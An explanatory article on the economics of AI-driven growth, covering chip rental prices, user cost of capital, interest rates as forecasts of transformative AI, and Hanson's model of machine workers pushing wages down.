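# How AI-driven growth could change the prices of computers, robots and labour

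## Capital goods, their prices, and the feedback from AI to hardware

A capital good is a produced thing that people use to make other things, such as a chip, a robot, a factory or a power plant. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on capital goods, and engineers already use it to help design them. If AI and robots came to do all the work of designing and building that hardware, an economy could produce new workers as well as new machines, and growth could speed up sharply.

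The price of the hardware is harder to predict. A machine that can do an engineer's work should be worth an engineer's pay to its owner, but if factories can make any number of these machines, they should sell for little more than they cost to make. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, pointed out that well-tested economic principles support both answers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do the kinds of work that ambitious human adults do.) Human pay also depends on which answer is right, because engineers would be in a much weaker position if the machines cost pennies than if they cost as much as an engineer.

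### Buying a taxi and hiring one

Suppose a driver can buy a taxi for $40,000 or hire one from a fleet for $200 a week. The $40,000 is the purchase price, and the weekly charge is a rental price, which is the cost of using a capital good for a period. An owner also bears a rental price, but it is implicit. If the taxi loses $8,000 of its resale value over a year, and the $40,000 would have earned $2,000 in the bank, using the taxi for that year costs the owner $10,000, about the same as a year's hire.

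Schreyer, Diewert and Harrison (2005), in *Cost of Capital Services and the National Accounts*, break a rental price into these same parts: depreciation, a return on the money invested, and an allowance for any expected change in the good's market price. They treat capital goods as carriers of services. A taxi ride, for example, uses some hours of the car's service. A wage is likewise the rental price of a person's time, but labour has no purchase price because nobody may buy the person.

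A fleet will pay at most what one more car adds to its takings. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal product, and in a competitive market this determines what the input is paid, whether it is a car or a driver. The labour share is everything that people earn for their work divided by total income. In the American nonfarm business sector it was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI is only one of the possible causes.

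Whether something is cheap also depends on the unit its price is measured in. A relative price is the price of one thing measured in another. If drivers earn $20 an hour, the $40,000 taxi takes 2,000 hours of driving to buy. If wages double and the taxi's dollar price stays the same, it takes only 1,000 hours. A commenter on Byrnes's post applied this to chips, arguing that as factories make more of them, each chip's price falls as a fraction of the whole economy, but its price in dollars, rice or Berkeley houses could rise or fall.

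### Why the supply of people has limited growth

A fleet with ten drivers and ten cars gains a little from an eleventh car, which can replace one that breaks down, but almost nothing from a twelfth. Doubling both cars and drivers would roughly double the number of passengers carried, but the fleet can use its profits to buy only more cars, not more drivers.

Whole economies have had the same problem. Output can pay for more machines but does not produce more people, so each added machine has fewer people to work with it and adds less output than the one before. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another as their relative price changes. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. The paper takes the elasticity between machines and people to be no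 higher than one today. Lasting growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each hour of human work more productive. That technology has improved by about 2 per cent a year in the developed world. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates the limit with desktop computers, which now have 100 million times more transistors than a person could use in the 1970s but have not made anyone 100 million times more productive.

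Now let the taxis drive themselves. The twelfth car earns as much as the first, as long as there are passengers, and the fleet can grow out of its own profits. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case, in which machines replace people perfectly, as

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of people and B what one person produces. A is what one machine produces in a year, which can itself take the form of machines. If A is 0.3 and the owners reinvest everything the machines make, the stock of machines grows 30 per cent a year, before wear, with no new technology at all.

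The labour share in this economy is BL/(AK + BL). If it starts at one half, it falls to a third when the number of machines doubles, to a ninth after three doublings, and to below a thousandth after ten. The wage, B, stays the same throughout, while an enormous new income goes to the owners of machines. Trammell and Korinek show that wages can also rise or fall as the labour share collapses. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, abundant machines make human work more valuable. If robots become so productive that owners shift their capital out of the equipment that human workers use, wages can drop.

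The supply of machine labour for thinking work is already growing faster than any human population could. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that global research effort rises by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI systems' total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than humans'.

### Software, chip designs and factories

In a feedback loop, more output of something leads to more of the inputs that produce it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops involving AI in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

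- **Software.** AI systems develop better training algorithms, better training data and better ways of using computing power when a model runs. The same chips then support more or cleverer AI, which goes back to work on the software.
- **Chip technology.** AI takes over the research and design now done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs accelerators (chips built for AI calculations), TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. Each dollar then buys more calculation.
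- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories that make them. This loop needs physical labour, so it cannot close until robots can do the construction and the factory work.

The software and hardware feedback loops are likely to run at very different speeds. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two camps among people who have studied this. One expects the software loop to come first and last 3 to 12 months, with hardware following. The other expects little from software alone and a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots. The order matters for prices because better software, without new factories, would make every existing chip more useful and could raise its rental price. A hardware shortage would ease only if factories produced more hardware or began producing better designs.

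Profits connect the feedback loops. In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20, or even $200, which puts numbers on the puzzle about the engineer. The chip's current owner keeps the difference as profit, which gives everyone else a reason to build more chips. The article also describes how this expansion could stop. Without robots, AI can do only mental work, and once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each tiny decision, another chip would earn less than it cost to produce.

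### Steady growth and explosive growth

Exponential growth, however fast, has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In explosive growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares exponential growth with an explosive case that starts at today's pace, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before.

| Doubling of output | Exponential, 2% a year | Exponential, 30% a year | Explosive |
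|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 years | 2.6 years | 35 years |
| Second | 35 years | 2.6 years | 17.5 years |
| Third | 35 years | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Fourth | 35 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Fifth | 35 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| All five | 175 years | 13 years | 68 years |

By Jones's account, the United States economy has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. 80,000 Hours reports a rate of 30 per cent from modelling by the research group Epoch AI, for a world in which a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. Growth at that rate would transform an economy within a decade, but it would still not be explosive. The figures in the explosive column rise slowly for a lifetime and then overtake those in the other columns.

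The human population once grew explosively. According to Davidson and his co-authors, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 to 400 million, 140 years from 800 million to 1.6 billion, and 40 years from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. More people produced more food and more ideas for growing it, which allowed the population to grow further. This feedback stopped because richer societies no longer had more children as output rose. Machines that can do human work would restore it, since output could again be used to produce more workers. Whether growth then accelerates or settles at a higher rate depends on whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

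Economists use "singularity" for the far end of this. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two versions. In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. They obtain one by letting machines do all the production (Y = AK) while A improves at a steady rate g. With a fraction s of output reinvested, output grows at g + sA, less depreciation, and this climbs for as long as A does. In a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite at a finite date. The simplest equation with this property makes technology improve faster the more of it there is:

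dA/dt = A^(1+φ), with φ above zero

Its solution exceeds every finite value before the date t* = 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. The doubling times in the last column of the table follow the same pattern. Each is half the one before (35 years, 17.5, 8.75 and so on), so infinitely many doublings would fit within 70 years. Popular writing mixes the two meanings. Aghion and his co-authors interpret the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting infinite output at a finite date, and Ray Kurzweil, who names 2045, as predicting only a transition to ever-faster growth.

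No real economy can grow to infinity, so Davidson and colleagues treat any stretch of accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system nears some physical limit. The mathematics is useful for describing the climb but can't be used to predict the height of the plateau.

### A chip, an hour of the chip, and the work it does

The "price of AI" can mean the purchase price of a chip, the hourly rent for it, or the price of a task done on it, and these can move in opposite directions. Suppose an accelerator chip costs $35,000 and runs around the clock for four years, about 35,000 hours. The chip alone then costs $1 an hour. Electricity, the building, interest and the owner's margin bring the rent to $2 an hour. At that rent, a contract check that takes a program three minutes on this chip costs 10 cents.

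A year later, better software checks the contract in one minute, but a shortage has doubled the rent for an hour of computing to $4. Checking the contract now costs under 7 cents, a third less than before. The chip's purchase price may not have changed.

Companies that rent AI chips have faced rising prices, while customers who pay for AI answers may have seen them fall. Sellers quote rent in dollars per GPU-hour, an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that most AI runs on. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though some of that rise reflects a changing mix of chips and sellers. Each year for five years, according to 80,000 Hours, more efficient algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. If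 that pace held through the two years of Sarı's figures, the same chips could do nine times the work by the end, and a fixed piece of AI work became about 70 per cent cheaper even though the hourly rent rose to about two and a half times its earlier level.

Changes in hardware affect growth and then wages. The cost of making a chip or a robot determines how many of them a year's savings will buy. The size of that stock and the amount of work each machine does determine how fast output grows, and some of the new output pays for more hardware. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that AI workers can multiply at least as fast as manufacturers can make the hardware they run on, and that wages then fall unless other capital or technology keeps up. How soon that happens in any one job depends on the rent on the hardware. An accountant can still charge close to $60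 an hour while the computing that replaces an hour of their work rents for $60, but not once it rents for $2.

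## What a machine costs to use when its price is changing

The rent on a chip has to cover the owner's cost of holding it, including any loss in its value. Unlike a taxi, which loses value mainly because it ages, a chip can lose value without ageing, because buyers can get an identical new one for less next year.

### Interest, wear and the fall in price

Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $30,000, runs it for a year and sells it. At 5 per cent interest, the money tied up in the chip costs $1,500. Repairs that keep it as good as new cost 10 per cent of its price, or $3,000. The price of such chips falls by 35 per cent over the year, so the company sells it for $19,500 and loses another $10,500. Using the chip for the year therefore costs $15,000, or $1.71 for each of the 8,760 hours, before electricity and the building.

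If chips rented for more than this, investors would buy them to rent out, and rents would come down. If they rented for less, nobody would buy new ones until rents recovered. In a competitive market, therefore:

rental price = purchase price × (interest rate + wear + expected yearly rate of price fall)

Economists call this the user cost of capital. Its standard form comes from Dale Jorgenson, who used it in the 1960s to explain how much businesses invest. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses the same relation without wear, in a model where ever-cheaper computers eventually pull wages down with them. An investor in that model who buys a little computing power and sells it a moment later breaks even only if the earnings in between cover the interest and the loss on resale:

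marginal product = (I − growth rate of P) × P

Here I is the interest rate and P is the price of computers. When the price is falling, its growth rate is negative, so subtracting it raises the cost of using a computer.

Now suppose that AI has sped up the economy so much that lenders demand 50 per cent interest and buyers expect chip prices to fall by 70 per cent in a year. The chip still sells for $30,000, but using it for a year now costs $15,000 in interest, $3,000 in wear and $21,000 in lost value, a total of $39,000, or $4.45 an hour. Even if the purchase price halved to $15,000, a year's use would cost $19,500, which is more than a year's use of the $30,000 chip cost in calmer times. A lower purchase price therefore does not necessarily make a machine cheaper to use. The price would have to drop to about $11,500 before the chip was as cheap to use as it had been at first.

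### When buyers expect the price to rise

If buyers expect chip prices to rise 20 per cent over the year, the formula adds 5 per cent for interest and 10 per cent for wear, then subtracts 20 per cent for the price rise. The rental price of a $30,000 chip is then −5 per cent of its price, or −$1,500. An owner could leave the chip unused and still make $1,500 by selling it a year later.

On those terms, everyone would want to buy at $30,000 and nobody would sell. Suppose buyers are confident that the price next year will be $36,000, and that a chip can earn $10,000 in the meantime. They will bid today's price up to $40,000, where a year's interest of $2,000, wear of $4,000 and an expected resale loss of $4,000 add up to the $10,000 the chip earns. The forecast for next year is still $36,000, but that is now a 10 per cent fall from today's price instead of a 20 per cent rise.

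The expected rise in a chip's price could not stay above 15 per cent, because a rise of that size is just enough to cover interest and wear even if the chip sits idle. Prices can rise faster if buyers do not expect it, or if a manufacturer keeps its list price low and rations its chips among favoured customers. In the second case, the chip's true price is its resale price.

### Buying now or waiting

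A company that delays buying a chip for a year avoids that year's interest, wear and price fall, but gives up what the chip would have earned. In the first example, waiting saves $15,000. If the chip would earn only $10,000 a year, the company does best to wait until the price falls to $20,000, when a year's use costs $10,000, though buying immediately might still be profitable in the long run. With the price falling 35 per cent a year, the wait is about eleven months.

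If a boom is large enough, expecting hardware to get much cheaper is no reason to put off buying it. The chip in 80,000 Hours' example, which does $20 of work an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, would earn about $158,000 a year after running costs. A buyer who waited a year would give that up to save $15,000. Even at 50 per cent interest, and with the chip worthless after twelve months, owning it for the year would cost only about $48,000 including repairs.

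Competition can also remove the gain from waiting. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, points out that few investors have a long-term right to a project, so each project starts about as soon as somebody expects an ordinary return from it, even if everyone would have earned more by starting later. Microsoft's hold on PC operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but companies had earlier competed for that position in an open race, and they spent more on the race because of the profits that would follow. An AI company that fears losing its customers to a rival may likewise buy chips that would be a poor investment for a monopolist.

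### What an existing chip is worth

The owner of a chip holds a claim on all its future rent. To value the claim, a buyer adds up the rents and counts later ones for less. With interest at 5 per cent and wear at 10 per cent, each year's delay divides the value of a rent by 1.15:

value today = R₁/1.15 + R₂/1.15² + R₃/1.15³ + …

R₁ is the rent for the first year, R₂ for the second, and so on. If the rent starts at $15,000 and falls by 35 per cent a year, the sum is $30,000, which is the price in the first example. The table compares this with two short booms. After each boom, chips are so plentiful that one rents for only $1,000 for a year and then earns no rent at all.

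| Yearly rent | Value today, 5% interest | Value today, 50% interest |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000, then falling 35% a year | $30,000 | $15,800 |
| $39,000 for one year, then $1,000 | $34,700 | $24,800 |
| $39,000 for two years, then $1,000 | $64,100 | $39,900 |

At 5 per cent interest, news of a two-year boom more than doubles the value of a chip that will be scrap in three years. The chip is worth $34,700 after one year and about $870 after two. Old chips can therefore have high resale prices even if a glut is two or three years away, but those prices imply that buyers expect to collect a good deal of rent before the glut arrives.

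Most of the gain goes to whoever owned the chip when the news came. Someone who then buys it for $64,100 earns only the ordinary 5 per cent return, and loses heavily if the glut arrives a year early.

A rise in interest rates lowers every value in the table, because future rents are worth less today. It also raises the rent that a new chip of a given price must earn. This second effect is proportionally larger for things that last longer. If a power plant wears by 3 per cent a year and its price is steady, raising the interest rate from 5 to 31 per cent more than quadruples the cost of a year's use, from 8 to 34 per cent of the plant's price. The same rise increases the yearly cost of the $30,000 chip by only about half, from $15,000 to $22,800, because the expected fall in the chip's price already makes up most of its cost.

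### Why fast growth raises interest rates

For an economy growing at 30 per cent a year, a standard theory predicts an interest rate of roughly 31 per cent, far above today's rates, partly because people would want money to invest. If ten machines can produce three more in a year, their owner will not lend at 5 per cent, and others will borrow at 20 per cent to buy machines.

Savers would also ask for more. Imagine someone who expects to spend 30 per cent more next year than this year. An extra dollar will matter less to them then, because they will already have bought the things they want most. On a common assumption (logarithmic utility), a dollar's value to its owner is inversely proportional to how much they already spend, so next year's dollar is worth only 1/1.3, or 77 cents, of this year's. They will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.30, plus a little for impatience. Economists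 write this as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the interest rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1. Growth of 1 per cent then gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

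The implied interest rate depends heavily on σ, which is usually reported to lie between 0.2 and 2. When σ is 2, growth of 30 per cent implies an interest rate of 16 per cent, and when σ is 0.5, it implies 61 per cent. Hanson's 1998 essay uses the same rule with a higher rate of impatience, 3 per cent. It infers that the return on capital rose from 3 per cent in 1750 to 5 per cent in 1995, as yearly growth per person rose from zero to 2 per cent.

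### Bond yields as a forecast of AI

If fast growth raises interest rates, investors who expect it should already be demanding higher rates on long-term loans. In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to test whether investors expected transformative AI, which they define as AI with at least as profound an effect as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Their benchmarks are growth above 30 per cent a year for a good outcome and human extinction for a bad one. Either prospect should raise real interest rates, because people have little reason to save for the future if they expect to be rich by then or to have died. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong about it.

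Share prices are a less reliable guide. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall.

An academic paper on this argument tests the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasts from 89 countries and inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are real rates. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. If this relationship, measured on small changes, held for a much larger one, the real rate would be near 16 per cent in an economy growing at 30 per cent.

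The evidence on how mortality affects saving and investment comes from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they are only indirect evidence of how bond markets would price the risk of the world ending.

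Real rates have risen since 2023. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. By August it was around 3 per cent, according to CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Halperin thinks such rates show that markets do not confidently expect growth of 10 or 30 per cent, but cannot reliably show whether they expect 5 per cent.

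An interest rate that looks ordinary can also be consistent with investors seeing a small chance of explosive growth. With log utility and 1 per cent impatience, the interest rate would be about 3 per cent if growth were certain to be 2 per cent. A one-in-ten chance each year of 30 per cent growth instead would raise it to just over 5 per cent.

Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in yields since 2023 is due to AI. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term American yields to it, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed 70 per cent of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity and 25 per cent to AI companies' borrowing. Investors quoted by CNA gave borrowing a much larger role. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August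 2026, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025. The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits instead. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he cites a week in November when AI shares fell sharply and long-term yields barely moved. If AI borrowing were the main cause, yields should have fallen too, though one week is limited evidence.

Surprisingly, bond yields have tended to fall when AI advances. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released major models. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was statistically significant only for the 17 dates around which forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved the expected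 arrival of general AI earlier. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases. Christensen and Rudebusch took their approach to dating AI news from the earlier paper, so their result is only partly independent confirmation.

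On the simple Ramsey account, if investors accept lower yields after a better AI model is released, they must expect slower growth or think disaster is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations that fit with faster growth. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. By contrast, they report that Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from technology companies' investment that expected growth is high, though very uncertain (*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

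Uncertainty alone is a reason to doubt the Ramsey rule as a guide to interest rates during AI-driven growth. A worker might have a 90 per cent chance of earning 30 per cent more next year and a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of their income to automation. Their income would grow by 19 per cent on average. But with log utility, a dollar would be so valuable to them in the bad case that they would save even if they expected to lose 15 per cent of the money. If enough people were in that position, their saving would push interest rates down just as growth accelerated.

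New and better products could have a similar effect. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that people may want to save more if money will buy much better things in the future than it does today. A dollar saved for a cure that does not yet exist could be worth more than a dollar spent now. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. Envy could also break it. If people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's, growth that made everyone richer would not make an extra dollar matter less to them. Neither new goods nor envy would cancel the effect of expected extinction.

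In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, interest rates fall even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the return on safe loans drops to nearly zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to more than 20. Bond yields would then be a poor guide to the cost of using a chip, because the chip's price may collapse and its owner will want a return closer to that on shares. At a required return of 20 per cent, with the original wear and price fall, the $30,000 chip must earn $19,500 a year, or $2.23 an hour.

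## Hanson's model: cheaper computers, faster growth and falling wages

If computers can do people's jobs, the rent on a computer limits what an employer will pay a person. Hanson (1998) announced a model of this to a mailing list that September, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The rental formula for computers in the last section comes from the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the paper's model, wages rise while computers are mainly tools. Once computers are cheap enough to replace workers, the economy grows ten times faster and wages fall as fast as computer prices.

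### Computers as tools and as workers

Hanson begins with a standard production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Hanson sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour (α), 0.5 for other capital (β) and 0.02 for computers (γ), so 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent, and 1 per cent more computers raises it by about 0.02 per cent. Doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71 per cent. Hanson chose these diminishing returns because growth could otherwise accelerate without limit.

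Ordinary computers make labour more valuable in this equation. To let computers replace labour too, Hanson splits it into two parts, L = H + U, where H is people and U is machines that can each do one person's work. The economy can spend its output in four ways:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption, and the marks on K, M and U mean the amount added each year. P is the price of a computer in units of output, and it is the same whether the computer runs a spreadsheet or does somebody's job.

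### When a machine worker is worth buying

Before there are any machine workers, the wage equals labour's marginal product, αY/H, which is a quarter of output per person. Wages therefore rise in step with output per person, by 2.8 per cent a year on Hanson's numbers.

Suppose a person earns $50,000 a year and a computer able to do the same work costs $5 million a year to rent. Nobody will use the computer at that price. But if computer prices halve every two years, so does the rent, and after about 12 years it meets the growing wage at roughly $71,000. From then on, investors buy machine workers whenever labour earns more than the rent, and the extra labour brings pay back down. The wage therefore follows the rent on a computer. If interest rates stay the same, it falls to about $35,000 after two more years, cancelling 25 years of earlier growth, and to $2,200 after ten.

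Falling computer prices close most of the gap, but rising wages would eventually close it on their own, as Trammell and Korinek point out. If computer prices never fell, wages in Hanson's model would grow by about 1.4 per cent a year and take more than three centuries to rise a hundredfold.

Wages fall in Hanson's model because machine workers keep getting cheaper. The arrival of machine workers alone is not enough to lower them. In one variant of the model by Trammell and Korinek, technology improves ordinary equipment but does not make the machines that replace people cheaper to build, and wages level off.

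### From 4.3 to 45 per cent growth

If interest rates are steady, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. The number of computers grows faster, because spending on them keeps pace with output and each dollar buys more every year. Putting these two facts into the production function gives:

growth of Y = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of price fall) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and that the population grows by 1.5 per cent. Computer prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of 34.7 per cent a year. Before machine workers appear, the top of the fraction is 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7, or 2.07 per cent. Dividing this by 0.48 gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, which doubles output every 16 years.

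Once machines do the work, human population growth hardly matters to output. Computers take on labour's exponent, so α falls to zero and γ rises from 0.02 to 0.27. The top of the fraction becomes 1 + 0.27 × 34.7, or 10.4 per cent, and the bottom shrinks to 0.23. Growth is now 45 per cent a year at a continuous rate, which raises output by 57 per cent over a calendar year and doubles it every 18 months. Growth is faster partly because the top of the fraction is about five times larger, as the fast improvement in computers now applies to all labour. The bottom has also roughly halved, because more of what the economy produces can go back into making its own inputs.

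The result depends heavily on how fast computers get cheaper. The table applies the formula to slower price falls and keeps Hanson's other numbers.

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Wages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | Halve every 2 years |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | Halve every 4 years |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | Halve every 10 years |
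| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% | Stay level |

If computers never get cheaper, machines that can do every job raise growth by only about one and a half percentage points, partly because Hanson assumes strongly diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek's 2025 review has a version in which land, with a share of 5 per cent, is the only input that the economy cannot produce, and general technological progress of 1 per cent a year is enough for growth of 20 per cent a year. Weaker diminishing returns also speed up growth in Hanson's model. Raising all three exponents by a fifth, and lowering general progress so that growth starts at about the same rate, cuts the later doubling time from 18 months to less than six.

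When the economy grows by 45 per cent a year, the number of computers rises by 80 per cent a year, so output per worker, counting both people and machines as workers, falls as quickly as wages do. People could still grow rich if they keep a constant fraction of all capital, because their income per head then rises by more than 40 per cent a year, even as their wages fall to almost nothing.

### Jobs that only people can do

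Some customers may insist on being served by a person, perhaps for the status it brings. Hanson considers a case in which such jobs keep a 0.05 share of output, a fifth of labour's original 0.25. Output then grows by 31 per cent a year instead of 45, and doubles in 27 months instead of 18.

With this small share, wages rise in the long run instead of falling. The wage becomes 0.05Y/H, so it grows with output per person, by about 30 per cent a year. But wages would still fall at first. Only a fifth of workers hold these jobs at the start, and as everyone else moves into them, pay keeps falling along with the rent on computers. Wages recover only after nearly all workers have left the jobs that machines can do. The recovery also assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, can become waiters or musicians whom people will pay for.

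### Machines taking over one job after another

In the simplest model, computers become able to compete for every job at the same time. Hanson's second model has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs where the human advantage is larger.

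At the border, an employer must be indifferent between a person and a computer. If a person there does as much as 20 computers, the person earns the rent on 20 computers. So:

wage = human advantage at the border × rent on a computer

When the rent on computers halves, people move to jobs where their advantage over computers is larger. Wages rise by 50 per cent if the advantage at the new border between human and computer jobs is three times what it was at the old one, but fall by 25 per cent if it is only one and a half times as large.

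In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson compares jobs to a landscape with a rising sea. Machines do the jobs under water, and people do those on land. Each job that machines do better makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, for example, car designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. While the shore is steep, most people gain, as the car designers did. But if the sea reaches a wide plateau of jobs where people have about the same advantage over computers, a small further rise floods most of it, and wages fall.

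In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times larger in a job three quarters of the way up the range than in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years. Over that time the rent on a computer falls to a quarter and the human advantage at the border triples, so wages fall by a quarter, even though output per person more than doubles.

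Wages can keep growing in Hanson's model if there are always jobs that people do vastly better than machines, and if people's advantage rises steeply enough towards those jobs. His equations do not show whether such jobs exist. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) presents a more recent model in which wages also rise at first and then fall as automation spreads.

### How much higher interest rates would protect wages

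Hanson assumes that the interest rate is constant whenever growth is steady. The rate could still be much higher in an economy growing at 45 per cent than in one growing at 4.3 per cent, and it probably would be, according to the IEEE Spectrum article. A higher rate would raise the rent on computers and keep wages higher.

Under the Ramsey rule from the last section, with log utility and impatience of 2 per cent a year, the interest rate rises from about 6 per cent to 47 per cent. The yearly rent on a dollar's worth of computer is the interest rate plus the 35 per cent yearly fall in price, so it rises from 41 cents to 82. The machine worker in the earlier example costs about $172,000 to buy, and its yearly rent rises from $71,000 to $141,000. Two years later its price has halved, so it rents for about $70,000 again.

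The rise in interest rates therefore offsets about two years of falling computer prices, but only once. The rate then stays at its new level, and wages halve every two years as before. If people are less willing to move their spending between years (σ = 0.5 in the Ramsey rule), the rent nearly triples, which offsets three years. If interest rates do not rise at all, as some arguments in the last section suggest, the fall in wages is not delayed.

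Higher interest rates matter more for factories, roads and buildings, as they did for the power plant in the last section. These assets would have to earn 47 per cent a year instead of 6, so in Hanson's model they must shrink from about eight years' worth of output to one. This could happen only gradually, as output grew and investors put their money into computers instead. Hanson's formula compares steady growth before and after the change but leaves out the years in between.

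Growth in those years would be slower than the formula suggests. When machine workers first become worth buying, each costs about 60 per cent of yearly output per person. An economy that spent half its output on them would roughly double its labour force in a year, but with a labour exponent of 0.25, that would raise output by less than a fifth.

### Computers that get cheaper with experience

In the main model, computer prices halve every two years whatever happens to the economy. After ten years of 45 per cent growth, output would be 90 times larger, yet engineers would be improving computers no faster than before. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that letting technology speed up with the economy would make the transition faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the stronger objection that progress in chips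 should depend on the engineers, not on the calendar. If engineers ran on computers that doubled in speed after 18 months, the next doubling would take them nine months and the one after that four and a half. The example illustrates how odd a fixed timetable would be, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as a forecast.

When a reader suggested making technology depend on the economy instead of a fixed timetable, Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that such models can more easily produce large changes in growth. He kept the simpler fixed timetable to avoid being accused of having "cooked" the result.

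The paper tries one alternative, in which technology improves with experience. General technology rises with total past output raised to a power φ, and computer prices fall with total past computer use raised to a power ψ. With φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, the model reproduces the original 4.3 per cent growth and the halving of computer prices every two years.

The printed derivation contains a slip. It gives the rate of price fall as ψ times the growth of output, which would be less than 4 per cent a year. But experience builds up with the number of computers, and this grows faster than output because computers are getting cheaper. The correct rate is ψ/(1 − ψ) times the growth of output, or about eight times as fast as output grows. This gives the 35 per cent fall that Hanson wanted, and it also leads to the growth formula that the paper goes on to use:

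growth of Y = (α × growth of H) / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

The terms subtracted in the denominator measure how much an increase in output raises output further. When output is 1 per cent larger, the additional ordinary capital adds 0.5 per cent to output, and better general technology adds 0.23 per cent. The economy can also buy about 9 per cent more computers, which add 0.18 per cent. The total is 0.91 per cent. Because this is less than 1 per cent, each round of growth produces a slightly smaller one, and growth continues only because the population is growing.

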